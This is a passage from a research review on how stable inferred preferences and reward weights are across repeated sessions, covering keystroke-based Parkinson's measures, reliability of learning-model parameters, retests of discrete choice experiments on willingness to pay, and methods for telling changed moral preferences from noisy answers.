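Bondade then applied the method to 100 people with self-reported Parkinson's disease and 100 controls who had tapped on a smartphone for 20 seconds at a time. The speed weight correlated with group membership (−0.639) about as strongly as the average time between taps did (0.634). In a test that predicted each person's diagnosis from the others' data, the weight ranked a patient and a control correctly 86% of the time, compared with 80% for the average time between taps.

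This is evidence that the method distinguishes patients on another device, but not that a person's weight is stable across sessions there. Many participants tapped in several sessions, but Bondade pooled up to ten sessions per person into one fit. Fitting the sessions separately would have given a second retest. The weight's sign also depends strongly on the comparison group. Only 16% of the controls had a negative weight, whereas most typists in the keyboard data did. When the reward depends only on speed and each bin holds a fifth of the group's choices, a weight of zero means typing or tapping at the group's average speed.

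Before either analysis, Bondade tried a keystroke dataset called Tappy. In a sample of 80 people, none of four summary statistics differed significantly between patients and controls, and a classifier using them did worse than chance. He switched datasets because of these results. They are weak evidence about the speed weight, because the detailed account describes only summary statistics and no fitted rewards (although another passage calls the analysis IRL-based). The same kinds of statistics also failed to separate the groups in the keyboard data he used next, where the main result concerns severity. Still, the reported success came from the second dataset he tried.

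### Parameters of learning models

Models of learning from feedback have parameters that resemble parts of an inferred reward. In a typical task, a person chooses repeatedly between two pictures that pay out with different probabilities. The model gives each picture an expected payoff and, after each outcome, moves that expectation a fraction of the way towards the outcome. This fraction is the learning rate. A softmax rule with a scale parameter turns the expectations into choices. The researcher sets the payoffs, so these models estimate how people learn and how consistently they choose, but usually not what they want.

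Schaaf and colleagues tested two such tasks online, five weeks apart. In the bandit task, 69 people made 160 choices between pairs of pictures. In the reversal task, 47 people made 250 choices between two shapes, and the better shape changed from time to time. The researchers fitted each person alone and also with a hierarchical method, which uses the whole group's results to steady each person's estimates. They then simulated people whose parameters never changed and put them through the same two sessions. The ICCs were as follows:

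| Task and parameter | Fitted alone, real people | Fitted alone, simulated | Hierarchical, real people | Hierarchical, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, scale | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Bandit, learning rate for gains | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Bandit, learning rate for losses | 0.16 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.86 |
| Reversal, scale | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Reversal, learning rate for gains | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.01 | 0.58 |
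| Reversal, learning rate for losses | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.83 |

People whose learning didn't change between sessions would still get an ICC of only about 0.5 for some parameters, because 160 noisy choices are too few to estimate them precisely. The real participants' ICCs were even lower. Their personality scores had ICCs from 0.67 to 0.93, so careless answering can't easily explain the gap. Schaaf and colleagues conclude that people's learning really differed between sessions.

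That conclusion depends on the model being roughly right. The simulated people follow it exactly, but real people might not. Schaaf and colleagues raise the possibility, for example, that people stop learning halfway through and stick with one picture. The fitted learning rate would then depend partly on when they stopped. Karvelis and colleagues likewise note that their own simulations give a lower limit on the measurement error, because they leave out any mismatch between the model and the person.

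In one study, 39 people predicted 153 lottery draws using a chart of the true odds and advice from someone who was sometimes misleading. Over two weeks, the retest intraclass correlation (ICC) was below 0.5 for six of the seven model parameters and 0.56 for the seventh. The researchers also simulated choices from the fitted parameters and checked whether refitting recovered them. One learning rate was recovered almost perfectly, with an ICC of 0.96, but its retest ICC was still poor, so more choices in each session would do little to improve it. Three other parameters had recovery ICCs of around 0.5, so they could not have had high retest ICCs even if nobody had changed. The researchers suspected collinearity and fixed each of these three in turn, but the remaining parameters became no easier to recover, so collinearity is not the only reason a parameter can be hard to estimate.

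Pike, Board and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study of decisions as well as learning, *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters*. They gave 548 people five tasks and retested 115 of them after 14 days. The tasks included gambles, which reveal aversion to risk and loss, and offers of points for mental effort. The parameters from these tasks are closer to a reward than a learning rate is, since they describe how much someone dislikes losing or making an effort. The average reliability was 0.426 when the researchers compared each person's estimates from the two sessions, and 0.635 when they estimated the correlation between sessions inside the model, which allows for noise in the estimates. The abstract calls the reliability "good-to-excellent", but a researcher who plans to use individual estimates should expect a reliability closer to 0.426.

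In one task, where people judged the movement of dots and one answer was rewarded more often, three of the four parameters had a reliability of zero by every method. Only one of the four was hard to recover from simulated data, so at least two of the unreliable parameters could be measured well within a session but were not consistent between sessions.

Pike and colleagues also found that parameters that supposedly meant the same thing were barely related across tasks. The strongest correlation between scale-like parameters from two tasks was 0.227 in absolute value, or 0.345 after allowing for noise. A parameter that repeats after two weeks may therefore describe a stable way of doing one task rather than a general trait.

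### Practice effects

People often do a task differently the second time because they have done it before. Zorowitz, Karni and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research*, show how much this can change fitted parameters. In their game, robots enter a scanner and the player either presses a key to repair them or does nothing. The player can win points on some robots and lose points on others, and learns from feedback which ones need repair. People tend to act when they could win and hold back when they could lose, and the task measures that bias.

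In the first experiment, 103 people played on day 0, and most played again after 3, 14 and 28 days. They were right on 85% of trials on day 0 and close to perfect afterwards. Each type of robot that needed repair had a counterpart that didn't, so a player who noticed this could work out some answers by elimination. The parameters for sensitivity to reward and punishment almost tripled between day 0 and day 3, then levelled off.

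Outcome sensitivity acts as a scale parameter in this model, so it also reflects how consistently people choose. After three days, the players knew how the game worked and made fewer mistakes, so the threefold rise probably doesn't mean they cared three times as much about points. Raw reward weights would rise in the same way.

The two sensitivity parameters nevertheless had average rank correlations of 0.90 and 0.97 between sessions. Zorowitz and colleagues gave each session its own group average, so these figures, like a consistency ICC, are unaffected by a rise that everyone shares. Practice lowered the correlations more for parameters on which it made people alike. When nearly everyone plays almost perfectly, their biases can differ only a little, and the rank correlations for the tendencies to act for reward and to hold back from punishment were only 0.40 and 0.47.

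For a second experiment with 110 new players, the researchers replaced the 8 robots with 24, showed each one only 8 to 12 times, and made sure that one robot's answer gave no clue to another's. Practice effects on accuracy shrank, and the correlations for the two tendencies rose to 0.71 and 0.69. All these figures come from a model that estimates the sessions together, so they aren't comparable with Schaaf and colleagues' ICCs from separate fits. Karvelis and colleagues cite simulations in which individual estimates from such models gave ICCs that were too high. The improvement between the two experiments is better evidence than the correlations themselves, since both experiments used the same kind of model.

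Practice doesn't always matter this much. In the advice task, people relied on the adviser more in the second session, but this shared shift lowered the affected ICCs by only 0.02 to 0.03. If some people improve and others don't, however, the difference goes into the error term. Zorowitz and colleagues suggest a familiarization session before the first measurement, which would help with either problem. The typists in the keystroke study didn't need one, since most already knew how to type. This may be one reason their weights repeated so much better than learning rates do. Another is that finger stiffness persists over a month.

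### More choices or more days

Collecting more choices per session reduces the estimation noise but not the day-to-day changes in each person. Suppose the stable differences between people have a variance of 1, day-to-day changes add 0.5, and the noise from 160 choices adds another 1. The ICC is 1/2.5, or 0.40. With 640 choices in each session, the noise falls to 0.25 and the ICC rises to 0.57, but it can't exceed 0.67 however many choices each session includes. Spreading the 640 choices over four days and averaging the four estimates reduces both kinds of error and raises the ICC to 0.73. When a parameter is easy to recover from simulated data but has a low ICC between sessions, the researcher should therefore add days before adding choices.

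Mood may explain some of the day-to-day variation. In Schaaf and colleagues' bandit task, people who reported more stress learned faster from losses, but stress had no clear effect in the reversal task. Karvelis and colleagues cite a more intensive study in which mood explained only a small fraction of the variation within people, and most of that variation remained unexplained.

A longer gap between sessions gives people more time to change, but we can't tell from these studies how much the gap matters, because they also differ in task and fitting method. Zorowitz and colleagues list earlier retests of the go/no-go task in which the bias parameter had a reliability of 0.10 over 6 to 18 months and 0.25 over two weeks. The keystroke sessions were weeks to months apart and agreed far better than the sessions in either retest. A short gap doesn't guarantee high reliability, and it makes people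 more likely to remember the first session and show practice effects.

### Outliers and scoring

In samples of this size, a few people can determine the result. One parameter in the advice task describes how much a person's learning speeds up when the adviser seems changeable. Its ICC was 0.04 with all 39 people and 0.40 without the four who influenced it most. The second figure isn't reliable either, because Karvelis and colleagues picked the four for their effect on the result, and its confidence interval runs from 0.09 to 0.64. They reported both values, which shows how little the data constrain the ICC.

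The method that turns answers into a score can matter even more. In *Anxiety associated with perceived uncontrollable stress enhances expectations of environmental volatility*, Guitart-Masip, Walsh and colleagues (2023) gave 49 people the same questionnaires on stress, mood and anxiety twice, about three days apart. Scores from an exploratory factor analysis, which groups and weights the questions based on patterns in the data, had ICCs between 0.14 and 0.61. Adding up the answers on each scale gave ICCs between 0.75 and 0.95. Both methods used the same people's answers, so the low values came from the scoring rather than from any change in how people felt.

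## Stability of tastes and willingness to pay in choice experiments

The taste weights economists estimate from a discrete choice experiment (DCE) are much closer to an inferred reward than the parameters of learning models are. Economists have retested these weights on hundreds of people at a time, usually between two weeks and two years later.

### From choice cards to willingness to pay

In *Choice Consistency and Preference Stability in Test-Retests of Discrete Choice Experiment*, Brouwer, Logar and Sheremet (2016) surveyed 1,000 people in German-speaking Switzerland about removing traces of medicines, pesticides and other chemicals from waste water. They described each policy by four attributes: whether it lowers the risk to water life, whether it covers the whole country or only the respondent's canton, how many years scientists need to establish the health effects (5 to 20), and how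 much it adds to the household's yearly water bill (10 to 150 francs). Each person saw six cards and, on each, chose between two policies and a "no change" option.

Nobody could answer cards for every combination of attributes, so the researchers select combinations in which the attributes vary fairly independently. This avoids the collinearity that Bondade encountered with keystrokes.

The researchers then fit a softmax rule in which each option's reward is a weighted sum of its attributes. Dividing an attribute's weight by the cost weight and reversing the sign gives the willingness to pay (WTP) for it:

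$$\text{WTP}_k = -\frac{w_k}{w_{\text{cost}}}.$$

The table shows the average weights from the first Swiss survey. (They are averages because the model, a mixed logit, lets weights differ between people.)

| Attribute | Weight | WTP in francs a year |
|---|---|---|
| Low environmental risk | 1.039 | 80 |
| Whole country instead of canton | 0.540 | 42 |
| Each year of waiting for health knowledge | −0.064 | −5 |
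| Each franc on the water bill | −0.013 | – |

Suppose two policies both lower the risk. Policy A covers the whole country, delivers the health knowledge in 5 years and costs 100 francs. Policy B covers one canton, takes 15 years and costs 50 francs. Compared with B, A gains 0.540 for coverage and 0.640 for the ten years saved, and loses 0.650 for the extra 50 francs, so its reward is 0.53 higher. Someone with these weights would choose A over B about 63% of the time.

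### Choices, tastes and WTP can disagree

A retest can check whether people make the same choices, whether their taste weights are equal, and whether their WTP is equal.

Choices can change while tastes stay the same. If someone has a 63% chance of picking A over B each time she is asked, and her two answers are independent, she gives the same answer twice only 53% of the time (0.63² + 0.37²). Tastes can also change without affecting choices. Suppose someone who answers without any noise accepts national coverage for 20 extra francs and refuses it for 100. Her willingness to pay could rise from 30 to 90 francs between surveys, and she would still give the same two answers.

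Weights can also change while WTP stays the same. If someone answers more consistently the second time and all her weights double, she picks A 74% of the time instead of 63%, but national coverage is still worth 42 francs to her. If only the cost weight grows, from 0.013 to 0.020, the value of national coverage falls to 27 francs even though she cares as much about rivers as before.

If every true weight is the same in both surveys, willingness to pay (WTP) must be the same too. So when a study finds no difference in weights but a clear difference in WTP for the same people, at least one of the two test results is misleading.

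### The Swait and Louviere test

The weights absorb the scale parameter, so comparing them directly would make more consistent answers look like stronger tastes. Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere published the standard solution in 1993. It uses the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a fitted model gives to the choices people made. A value closer to zero means a better fit.

The researcher begins by fitting one model to the test and another to the retest, and adds their log-likelihoods, $LL_1 + LL_2$. She then fits a single model to both datasets, with the same taste weights throughout but a free factor that multiplies all the weights in the retest. This factor is the relative scale. Forcing the tastes to be equal can only worsen the fit, and the test statistic is twice the loss:

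$$LR = -2\left[LL_{\text{pooled}} - (LL_1 + LL_2)\right].$$

If the statistic is larger than chance would produce, the analyst rejects equal tastes and stops, because a relative scale has no clear meaning when tastes differ. Otherwise she fits the pooled model again with the relative scale fixed at 1. She then uses twice the further loss in log-likelihood to test whether people were equally consistent in both surveys.

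Brouwer and colleagues repeated their survey after 6 and 24 months, with the same cards in the same order. For the 304 people who took part in the six-month retest, the separate models had log-likelihoods of −1287.117 and −1305.354, for a total of −2592.471. The pooled model with a free scale had a log-likelihood of −2594.207, which gives a likelihood-ratio statistic of 3.47. Brouwer and colleagues use 11 degrees of freedom, and the statistic is well below the corresponding 5% threshold of 19.7, so the test does not reject equal tastes. Counting parameters gives 9 degrees of freedom and a threshold of 16.9, but this changes none of their conclusions. Fixing the scale lowered the log-likelihood to −2594.370, which gives a statistic of 0.33 against a threshold of 3.84, so equal scale is not rejected either.

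In their other four comparisons, the model with a fixed scale appears to fit better than the one with a free scale. This should not happen, since a free scale can always take the value 1. In three of the four, the two log-likelihoods were probably swapped in print, because the published test of tastes matches the value in the wrong column. The conclusions about tastes are the same either way.

In Germany, by contrast, the test clearly rejected equal tastes. Liebe, Meyerhoff and Hartje (2012), in *Test–Retest Reliability of Choice Experiments in Environmental Valuation*, asked 172 people the same five questions about wind farms twice, eleven months apart. The statistic for equal tastes was 75.4 even with a free scale. Their log-likelihoods don't support their report that people chose more consistently the second time, with a relative scale of 1.08, or their suggestion of a weak learning effect.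 Freeing the scale improves the log-likelihood only from −1444.31 to −1444.13, a statistic of 0.36.

### When the cost weight is close to zero

Because WTP is a ratio of weights, researchers can compare it between surveys without first settling how consistent people were.

However, dividing by an estimated cost weight makes WTP sensitive to errors in that estimate. With 1,000 people, the standard error of the Swiss cost weight was 0.001. With 131 people, it would be nearly three times as large, so a true cost weight of 0.013 could plausibly be estimated as 0.008 or 0.018. National coverage would then seem to be worth 68 or 30 francs instead of 42. If the true cost weight were 0.003, an error of the same size could bring the estimate to zero, making WTP infinite, or below zero, giving WTP the wrong sign.

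Differences between people make this worse. In the first Swiss survey, the cost weight had a mean of −0.013 and a standard deviation of 0.028 across people, and the model assumed a normal distribution. Taken literally, these figures imply that about a third of the population would prefer the more expensive of two otherwise identical policies, and that many others would hardly care about money. Dividing by weights that are close to zero or have the wrong sign produces absurd estimates of willingness to pay.

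Researchers can avoid the division by rewriting the model so that WTP is itself the parameter they estimate. Matthews, Scarpa and Marsh, in *Stability of willingness-to-pay for coastal management*, use the form

$$U = \lambda(\omega \cdot x - p) + \varepsilon,$$

where $x$ lists the attributes, $p$ is the price and $\omega$ holds the WTP for each attribute. The factor $\lambda$ combines scale with sensitivity to cost, and they force it to be positive, so nobody in the model likes paying. Brouwer and colleagues also estimated their WTP values in this form. It removes the absurd ratios, but choices that contain little information about cost still give imprecise values.

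### How often people choose the same option again

Health economists use DCEs to value states of health. Each card describes two states by attributes such as pain and mobility, and people choose the one they would rather live in. Three retests used questionnaires that are common in clinics and research. *Test-Retest Reliability of Discrete Choice Experiment for Valuations of QLU-C10D Health States* (Gamper, Holzner and colleagues) reports a retest of an instrument for cancer patients, in which the respondents were members of the general public in Germany and France. *Test-Retest Reliability of EQ-5D-5L Valuation Techniques* (Purba, Hunfeld and colleagues) reports a retest in Indonesia, and *Discrete choice experiment with duration versus time trade-off* (Xie, Wu and Chen, 2022) reports one in China.

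| Study | Interval | People | Options per card | Identical choices | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamper and colleagues, Germany | 4–6 weeks | 300 | 2 | 80.2% | 0.61 |
| Gamper and colleagues, France | 4–6 weeks | 305 | 2 | 70.6% | 0.41 |
| Purba and colleagues | 2 weeks | 226 | 2 | 72.5% | about 0.45 |
| Xie and colleagues | 2 weeks | 162 | 2 | 76.4% | 0.53 |
| Liebe and colleagues | 11 months | 172 | 3 | 59% | 0.38 |
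| Brouwer and colleagues | 6 months | 131 | 3 | 62.5% | about 0.4 |
| Brouwer and colleagues | 24 months | 131 | 3 | 58.9% | about 0.3 |

The approximate kappas are calculated from the percentages, assuming people chose the two main options equally often. Raw agreement is much higher in the health studies than in the environmental ones, partly because repeated choices match by chance more often with two options than with three. Measured by kappa, the French respondents were barely more consistent over one month than the German respondents in the wind-farm study were over eleven months.

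A good part of the inconsistency in answers after six months comes from noise already present within a single sitting. In the first Swiss survey, 250 people saw one card twice within a few minutes, and only 80% of them chose the same option both times. After six months, the figure was 63%.

Remembering earlier answers could raise these percentages. Liebe and colleagues chose a long interval partly for that reason, but they also describe an earlier British experiment that suggests the effect is small. Students repeated 86% of their choices about knee treatments, both when they saw the cards again immediately and when they saw them two weeks later. If they had been copying remembered answers, the immediate figure should have been higher. A person can also repeat her answers after a year without remembering any card, by following the same rule of thumb. One such rule is to always choose "no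 change", which 7.6% of people did on all six cards in the Swiss retest after six months.

The people who return for a retest may also be unusual. *Preference Stability and Choice Consistency in Discrete Choice Experiments* (2015), a six-month retest on new food technologies, found that those who came back had already been more consistent in the first survey. It concludes that studies that ignore this overstate the population's consistency. Matthews and colleagues looked for a similar pattern between their second and third surveys and did not find one.

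### How much willingness to pay moves

Brouwer and colleagues estimated WTP for lowering the environmental risk in the whole country, in francs per household and year:

| Group | May 2012 | November 2012 | May 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 304 people in the first retest | 105.6 | 140.9 | – |
| 245 people in the second retest | 106.9 | – | 86.7 |
| 131 people in all three surveys | 102.7 | 76.7 | 86.8 |

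They emphasize the decline over two years, but between May and November 2012, WTP rose by a third in the full group of 304 people and fell by a quarter in a subset of 131. If the full group's WTP is a simple average across its members, WTP among the other 173 must have risen from about 108 francs to about 190. It is hard to think of a change in Swiss rivers that would raise WTP in one part of the sample and lower it in the other. Unstable estimation is a likelier explanation, especially since the test of tastes for the same 304 people found almost perfect agreement.

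Some of the reported statistical significance is also hard to believe. The difference between 76.7 and 86.8 francs has a test statistic of about 20, although the 95% interval around each value extends roughly 27 francs either way. Asking the same people twice can make the estimate of the difference more precise than the estimate of either value, but hardly by that much.

The order of survey questions can affect stated willingness to pay more than the date of the survey does. Brouwer and colleagues also asked people to name the most they would pay for the same policy. In the third survey, people who heard this question before the choice cards gave an average of 157 francs, and those who heard it afterwards gave 95. This 62-franc gap is larger than any change over time in the table.

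On the Coromandel Peninsula in New Zealand, Matthews and colleagues had 387 people rank six plans for a beach in three surveys, each three months apart. The plans combined erosion protection with a decision on whether to allow building on the headland. Only 29% of the ranks were the same in the second survey as in the first, against 17% for random ranking, although people repeated their top choice 42% of the time. Equal tastes failed the test even with a free scale. Mean WTP, in dollars a year, moved as follows:

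| | First survey | Second survey | Third survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring the dunes | 88 | 32 | 61 |
| Building on the headland | −84 | −76 | −155 |
| A sea wall | 50 | 10 | 14 |

The second and third surveys did not agree better than the first and second, as they should have if people had been discovering what they wanted through practice. Matthews and colleagues conclude that people may have formed their preferences anew each time, or may have learned nothing because they never saw the consequences of their answers. The coefficients all kept the same signs, and the sea wall kept its low position. Matthews and colleagues also state that the headland always mattered most, but the dunes were slightly ahead in the first survey.

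The health studies include no price, so they compare the relative weights of health problems instead of WTP. In Indonesia, these weights had shifted after two weeks, even though people repeated nearly three quarters of their choices. In China, the order of the weights was fairly stable, but Xie and colleagues want a larger sample before judging the differences in their size. The German and French retests produced intraclass correlations above 0.79 for the health values, which Gamper and colleagues take as evidence of stable preferences. Average values still differed between test and retest by 0.08 in Germany and 0.05 in France. On a scale where full health is 1 and death is 0, a treatment effect of that size could be worth paying for, and Gamper and colleagues warn that any threshold for a meaningful change has to allow for this retest difference.

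### A pandemic between two surveys

In a December 2019 survey, residents of Flanders chose between pairs of vaccination programmes competing for public money. The programmes differed in the deaths and illnesses they would prevent, the income of the people affected, the costs of the disease, the certainty that the vaccine works and the chance of eradicating the disease. Luyten and Kessels (2023), in *Stability of Stated Preferences*, repeated the survey in April 2020, during Belgium's first COVID-19 lockdown. Removing careless answers left 1,636 people in the first survey and 1,127 in the second, with 612 in both.

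Preventing deaths became less important to the 612 people who answered both times, although Luyten and Kessels had expected the emergency to make it more important. The average weight on a prevented death fell from 0.924 to 0.642, while the weight on a prevented case of lifelong illness rose slightly, from 0.082 to 0.089. The researchers speculate that daily death tolls in the news had dulled people's reactions. Eradication and certainty became more important across the full samples, but the researchers did not find this among the 612, so some of the apparent change may reflect differences in who answered each time.

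Luyten and Kessels call the changes relatively small, given how extreme the circumstances were. That judgement depends on their measure of importance, which they derive from each attribute's p-value. A p-value reflects the strength of the evidence that an attribute matters at all, and is a poor guide to how much it matters. The changes look larger in ratios of weights. In four months, the value of a prevented death fell by 36% relative to a case of lifelong illness, and the value of eradication rose by about 65% relative to a prevented death. The economic cost of a disease had no detectable influence in either survey.

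Most earlier studies of shocks found stable preferences. Luyten and Kessels list three such studies, all concerning water or the environment, which covered a period of extreme heat, the 2008 financial crisis and the first wave of COVID-19. The shock that Luyten and Kessels studied was directly related to the choices people were making, which may be why it affected their preferences.

A similar change occurred in Denmark over five years. *Stability of Danish Population Health Preferences Over Time* (2025) compares choices between health states made in 2019 with those made by about 1,000 matched respondents in 2024, after the pandemic and the outbreak of war in Ukraine. The order of the health problems was the same, but mobility and self-care had become more important, and pain and anxiety less so. The study concludes that preferences "appeared stable", but because different people answered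 each time, this applies only to the population, not to individuals.

### Failing to find a difference

Researchers usually call preferences stable when a test fails to reject equality. In the Swiss study, WTP estimated from the choice cards of 131 people fell by 15% over two years, and Brouwer and colleagues called it unstable. They called the amounts people named directly stable even though these fell by 18%, because with only 69 people in that comparison, the larger fall was not significant.

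A test of equality on a small sample can find no significant difference because it lacks the power to detect one. For the 131 people, the 95% intervals around the first and last WTP extend about 31 and 27 francs either way. If the two errors are independent, the change would have to exceed about 40 francs, or 40% of the original value, to be significant. This threshold is the minimal detectable change from the keystroke study, applied to a group average.

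Matthews and colleagues report that willingness to pay (WTP) was more stable among people who felt certain of their choices. For these 180 people, the test did not reject equal tastes once the scale was allowed to vary. But their mean WTP for a sea wall went from $78 to $47 to $16, and the 90% interval around the first value ran from −$1,024 to $1,185. People who feel certain may well have more stable tastes, but with intervals that wide, the test was very unlikely to detect a change.

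Splitting the data into many small tests also makes a change easier to miss. In Indonesia, Purba and colleagues also used the time trade-off, in which people state how many years in full health they would consider as good as a longer time in a worse state. Values for 82 of the 86 health states did not change significantly between test and retest, but the average across all the states rose by 0.042, which was significant. Testing many weights together can, in turn, miss a change in just one of them. If only the cost weight changes, it might add 5 to the Swait and Louviere statistic, enough to be significant in a test of that weight alone but far below the 19.7 needed in the joint test.

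To show stability, a researcher has to decide beforehand the largest change that would be unimportant, then show that the whole confidence interval for the change lies within that limit in either direction. For the 245 people in the second Swiss retest, WTP fell by 20 francs, with an interval from a fall of about 50 to a rise of about 10 (again assuming independent errors). If 20 francs is the largest unimportant change, these data establish neither stability nor change.

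### Stable averages, changing people

Even a precisely estimated average can stay stable while individual respondents change their choices. In the wind-farm study, respondents chose the option without a surcharge 321 times in the first survey and 299 times in the second, out of 860 choices. These totals are close, but respondents chose that option both times in only 203 cases. Liebe and colleagues found no significant asymmetry in the switches between options, which means that switches in one direction roughly balanced switches in the other. The same result would be expected if people answered at random in both surveys.

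Tests of taste weights have this limitation too. Suppose half the population would pay 80 francs for national coverage and the other half nothing, and by the next survey the two halves have swapped. The mean is 40 francs both times and the spread is the same, so a test of equal weights would show perfect agreement, while the intraclass correlation between each person's two values would be close to −1. The average is still enough for a government's cost-benefit calculation, but not for a machine that serves one person according to the reward inferred from her earlier choices.

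### "Mostly stable"

Luyten and Kessels say that earlier retests mostly found similar results. They cite, among others, a 2016 systematic review of environmental DCEs by Rakotonarivo, Schaafsma and Hockley. Matthews and colleagues cite several of the same studies but conclude that stable WTP for the environment "appears to be the exception rather than the norm".

The two summaries can differ so much because the studies use different standards. Schaafsma, Brouwer and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal stability of preferences and willingness to pay for natural areas*, gave the same people the same choices a year apart. According to Matthews and colleagues, Schaafsma's team found "very good agreement" in WTP because the confidence intervals overlapped, although the means for some attributes changed by between −527% and +160%. A fall of more than 100% means the sign reversed. Overlap is a lenient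 standard, and less precise studies meet it more easily.

"Mostly stable" fairly describes which attributes people like and dislike, and usually roughly which ones matter most, but it overstates the stability of the amounts they are willing to pay. If the Swiss policy had cost each household 95 francs a year, it would have been worth its cost in May 2012 but not in November 2012 or May 2014, judging by the 131 people who answered all three surveys.

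## Telling a changed preference from a noisy answer

A person who answers the same question differently a week later may have changed what she values, or she may value the same things and have answered with some noise both times. A single pair of answers can't show which, but the two explanations predict different patterns of disagreement over many pairs.

### How often a stable chooser contradicts herself

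Under the softmax rule, someone with a fixed reward picks the better of two options with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-\beta\Delta)},$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in reward between them. Any one answer departs from her usual one with probability $1-p$. Two answers differ if exactly one of them is the unusual one, which has probability $2p(1-p)$.

| $\beta\Delta$ | Usual answer ($p$) | One answer departs from it | Two answers differ |
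|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Someone who gives her usual answer 90% of the time therefore contradicts herself in 18% of pairs, although her values never change.

Birnbaum and Bahra (2012), in *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency*, reverse this calculation to estimate the error rate from how often answers disagree. If two presentations of the same choice produce different answers 32% of the time, the error rate $1-p$ is 0.2. They assume that a person's true preference stays the same within a block of trials but may change between blocks, so they attribute disagreements within a block to error alone.

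They illustrate it with two invented people, who each complete 20 blocks. Every block contains two versions of a choice where one gamble is plainly better because, for any amount, it is at least as likely as the other to pay that much or more.

| | Jane | Joe |
|---|---|---|
| Times they chose the worse gamble | 13 of 40 | 12 of 40 |
| Blocks where their two answers disagreed | 9 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
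| Error rate this implies | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Blocks with the worse gamble twice, expected from error alone | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Blocks with the worse gamble twice, observed | 2 | 4 |

Jane's record fits someone who always prefers the better gamble but often chooses the other by mistake. Joe makes mistakes much less often, so his four blocks are hard to explain as error. Birnbaum and Bahra estimate that he really preferred the worse gamble in about a quarter of the blocks. He may have learned to avoid that gamble during the study.

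### Who should get the kidney

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years of life gained, time on the waiting list, dependants, drinking and past violent crimes. They planned five sessions of 60 comparisons each, and the sessions were about two days apart on average. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features in a new random order so that people wouldn't recognise them. The analysis covers only the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. Only 132 completed all five.

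On average, 6% to 20% of a person's answers differed from their most frequent one, depending on the comparison. The abstract describes this as how often people changed their response, which is a different quantity. Stable choosers with $p$ between 0.80 and 0.94 would produce the same figures, and two of their answers would differ 11% to 32% of the time. The measure also makes very noisy people look steadier than they are, because their usual answer is identified from the same answers being measured. Someone who answered six times by tossing a coin would give their more frequent answer 66% of the time on average.

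An earlier study, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), found similar rates in smaller groups. It ran up to ten sessions over two weeks and analysed 19 people in a first experiment and 52 in a second. People departed from their usual answer about 1% of the time or less on comparisons where nearly everyone agreed, and 10% to 14% of the time on the four that divided opinion. In one of these four, people chose between a patient who would gain 25 years of life and one who would gain 20 but had waited two years longer. Only 5 of the 52 in the second experiment answered all six repeated comparisons the same way every time.

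In both studies, people were less consistent when their fitted weights gave the two patients similar totals. Keswani and colleagues take this as a sign that the inconsistency isn't just "random noise", since it depends on how hard the person finds the decision, but softmax noise has the same pattern, as the first table shows. Boerstler and colleagues also found that unusual answers took longer than usual ones (13.7 against 9.1 seconds on one comparison). That makes carelessness an unlikely explanation, but it isn't evidence that anyone's values changed.

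### Comparing models from different sessions

Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. They measured how often two sessions' models made the same prediction on 10,000 random comparisons, correcting for chance much as Cohen's kappa does. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew (rank correlation −0.12). The noise in a stable chooser's answers doesn't depend on the time between sessions, so this is better evidence of change than the 6% to 20% figure.

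It is still weak evidence. The correlation is small, and its p-value of under 0.001 is too low if the test treated all pairs of sessions as independent, because a person with five sessions contributes ten overlapping pairs. The 132 people who finished make up a third of the sample but contribute about half of the pairs, and more than their share of the longest gaps. If their models agreed less than other people's at every gap, agreement would appear to fall with time even if nobody's preferences had changed. Comparing short and long gaps within the same people would rule this out.

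Boerstler and colleagues compared session models with a simulated person who applied a fixed list of rules without noise. In the second experiment, two models of the same real person agreed on 79.6% of all possible comparisons, and two models of the simulated person agreed on 88.6%. They conclude that people change how they decide between sessions. However, agreement would also be below 88.6% for a real person with fixed values and noisy answers. A fairer baseline would simulate each person using her own fitted weights and the noise in her answers.

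They were also surprised that models of different people agreed 73.4% of the time, almost as often as models of the same person. But the models compared between people were fitted to all of each person's sessions, while those compared within a person were fitted to only about 60 answers each. The smaller samples made the fits noisier, which lowered the agreement between models of the same person, so the six-point gap understates how much more people agree with themselves than with strangers.

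### Instability and prediction error

Keswani and colleagues tested how instability affects prediction by splitting people at the median on both measures, the consistency of their repeated answers and the agreement between their session models. On both measures, 147 people were stable and 153 were unstable. Neural networks trained on individual people had an error rate on unseen answers that was 16 percentage points higher in the unstable group. For a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers together, the difference was 5 points, but its error rate was higher than the individual networks' for all groups.

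Noise alone could produce such differences. If someone gives her usual answer 80% of the time, even a model that has her exact reward will mispredict about 20% of her answers. Keswani and colleagues therefore also trained models on one session and tested them on later ones, because constant noise can't make the error grow over time. In the unstable group, the error grew significantly for three of the four training sessions. Their regression for models trained on the first session implies that the error starts at about 24% and rises by about 3 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the number of questions since training, so most of it was present from the beginning.

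### What repeats within a session add

The kidney studies contain better evidence than any of these comparisons. Suppose a person picks patient A with probability $p_1$ in one session and $p_2$ in another. Her answers differ between the sessions with probability $p_1(1-p_2) + p_2(1-p_1)$. Within the sessions, they differ with probabilities $2p_1(1-p_1)$ and $2p_2(1-p_2)$. Subtracting the average of the last two from the first leaves

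$$(p_1 - p_2)^2.$$

The excess of disagreement between sessions over disagreement within them is the squared change in her choice probability. If nothing changed, it is zero however noisy she is. How it varies with the gap also helps to identify the kind of change, as these invented rates of disagreement show:

| | Same session | Next session | Four sessions later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
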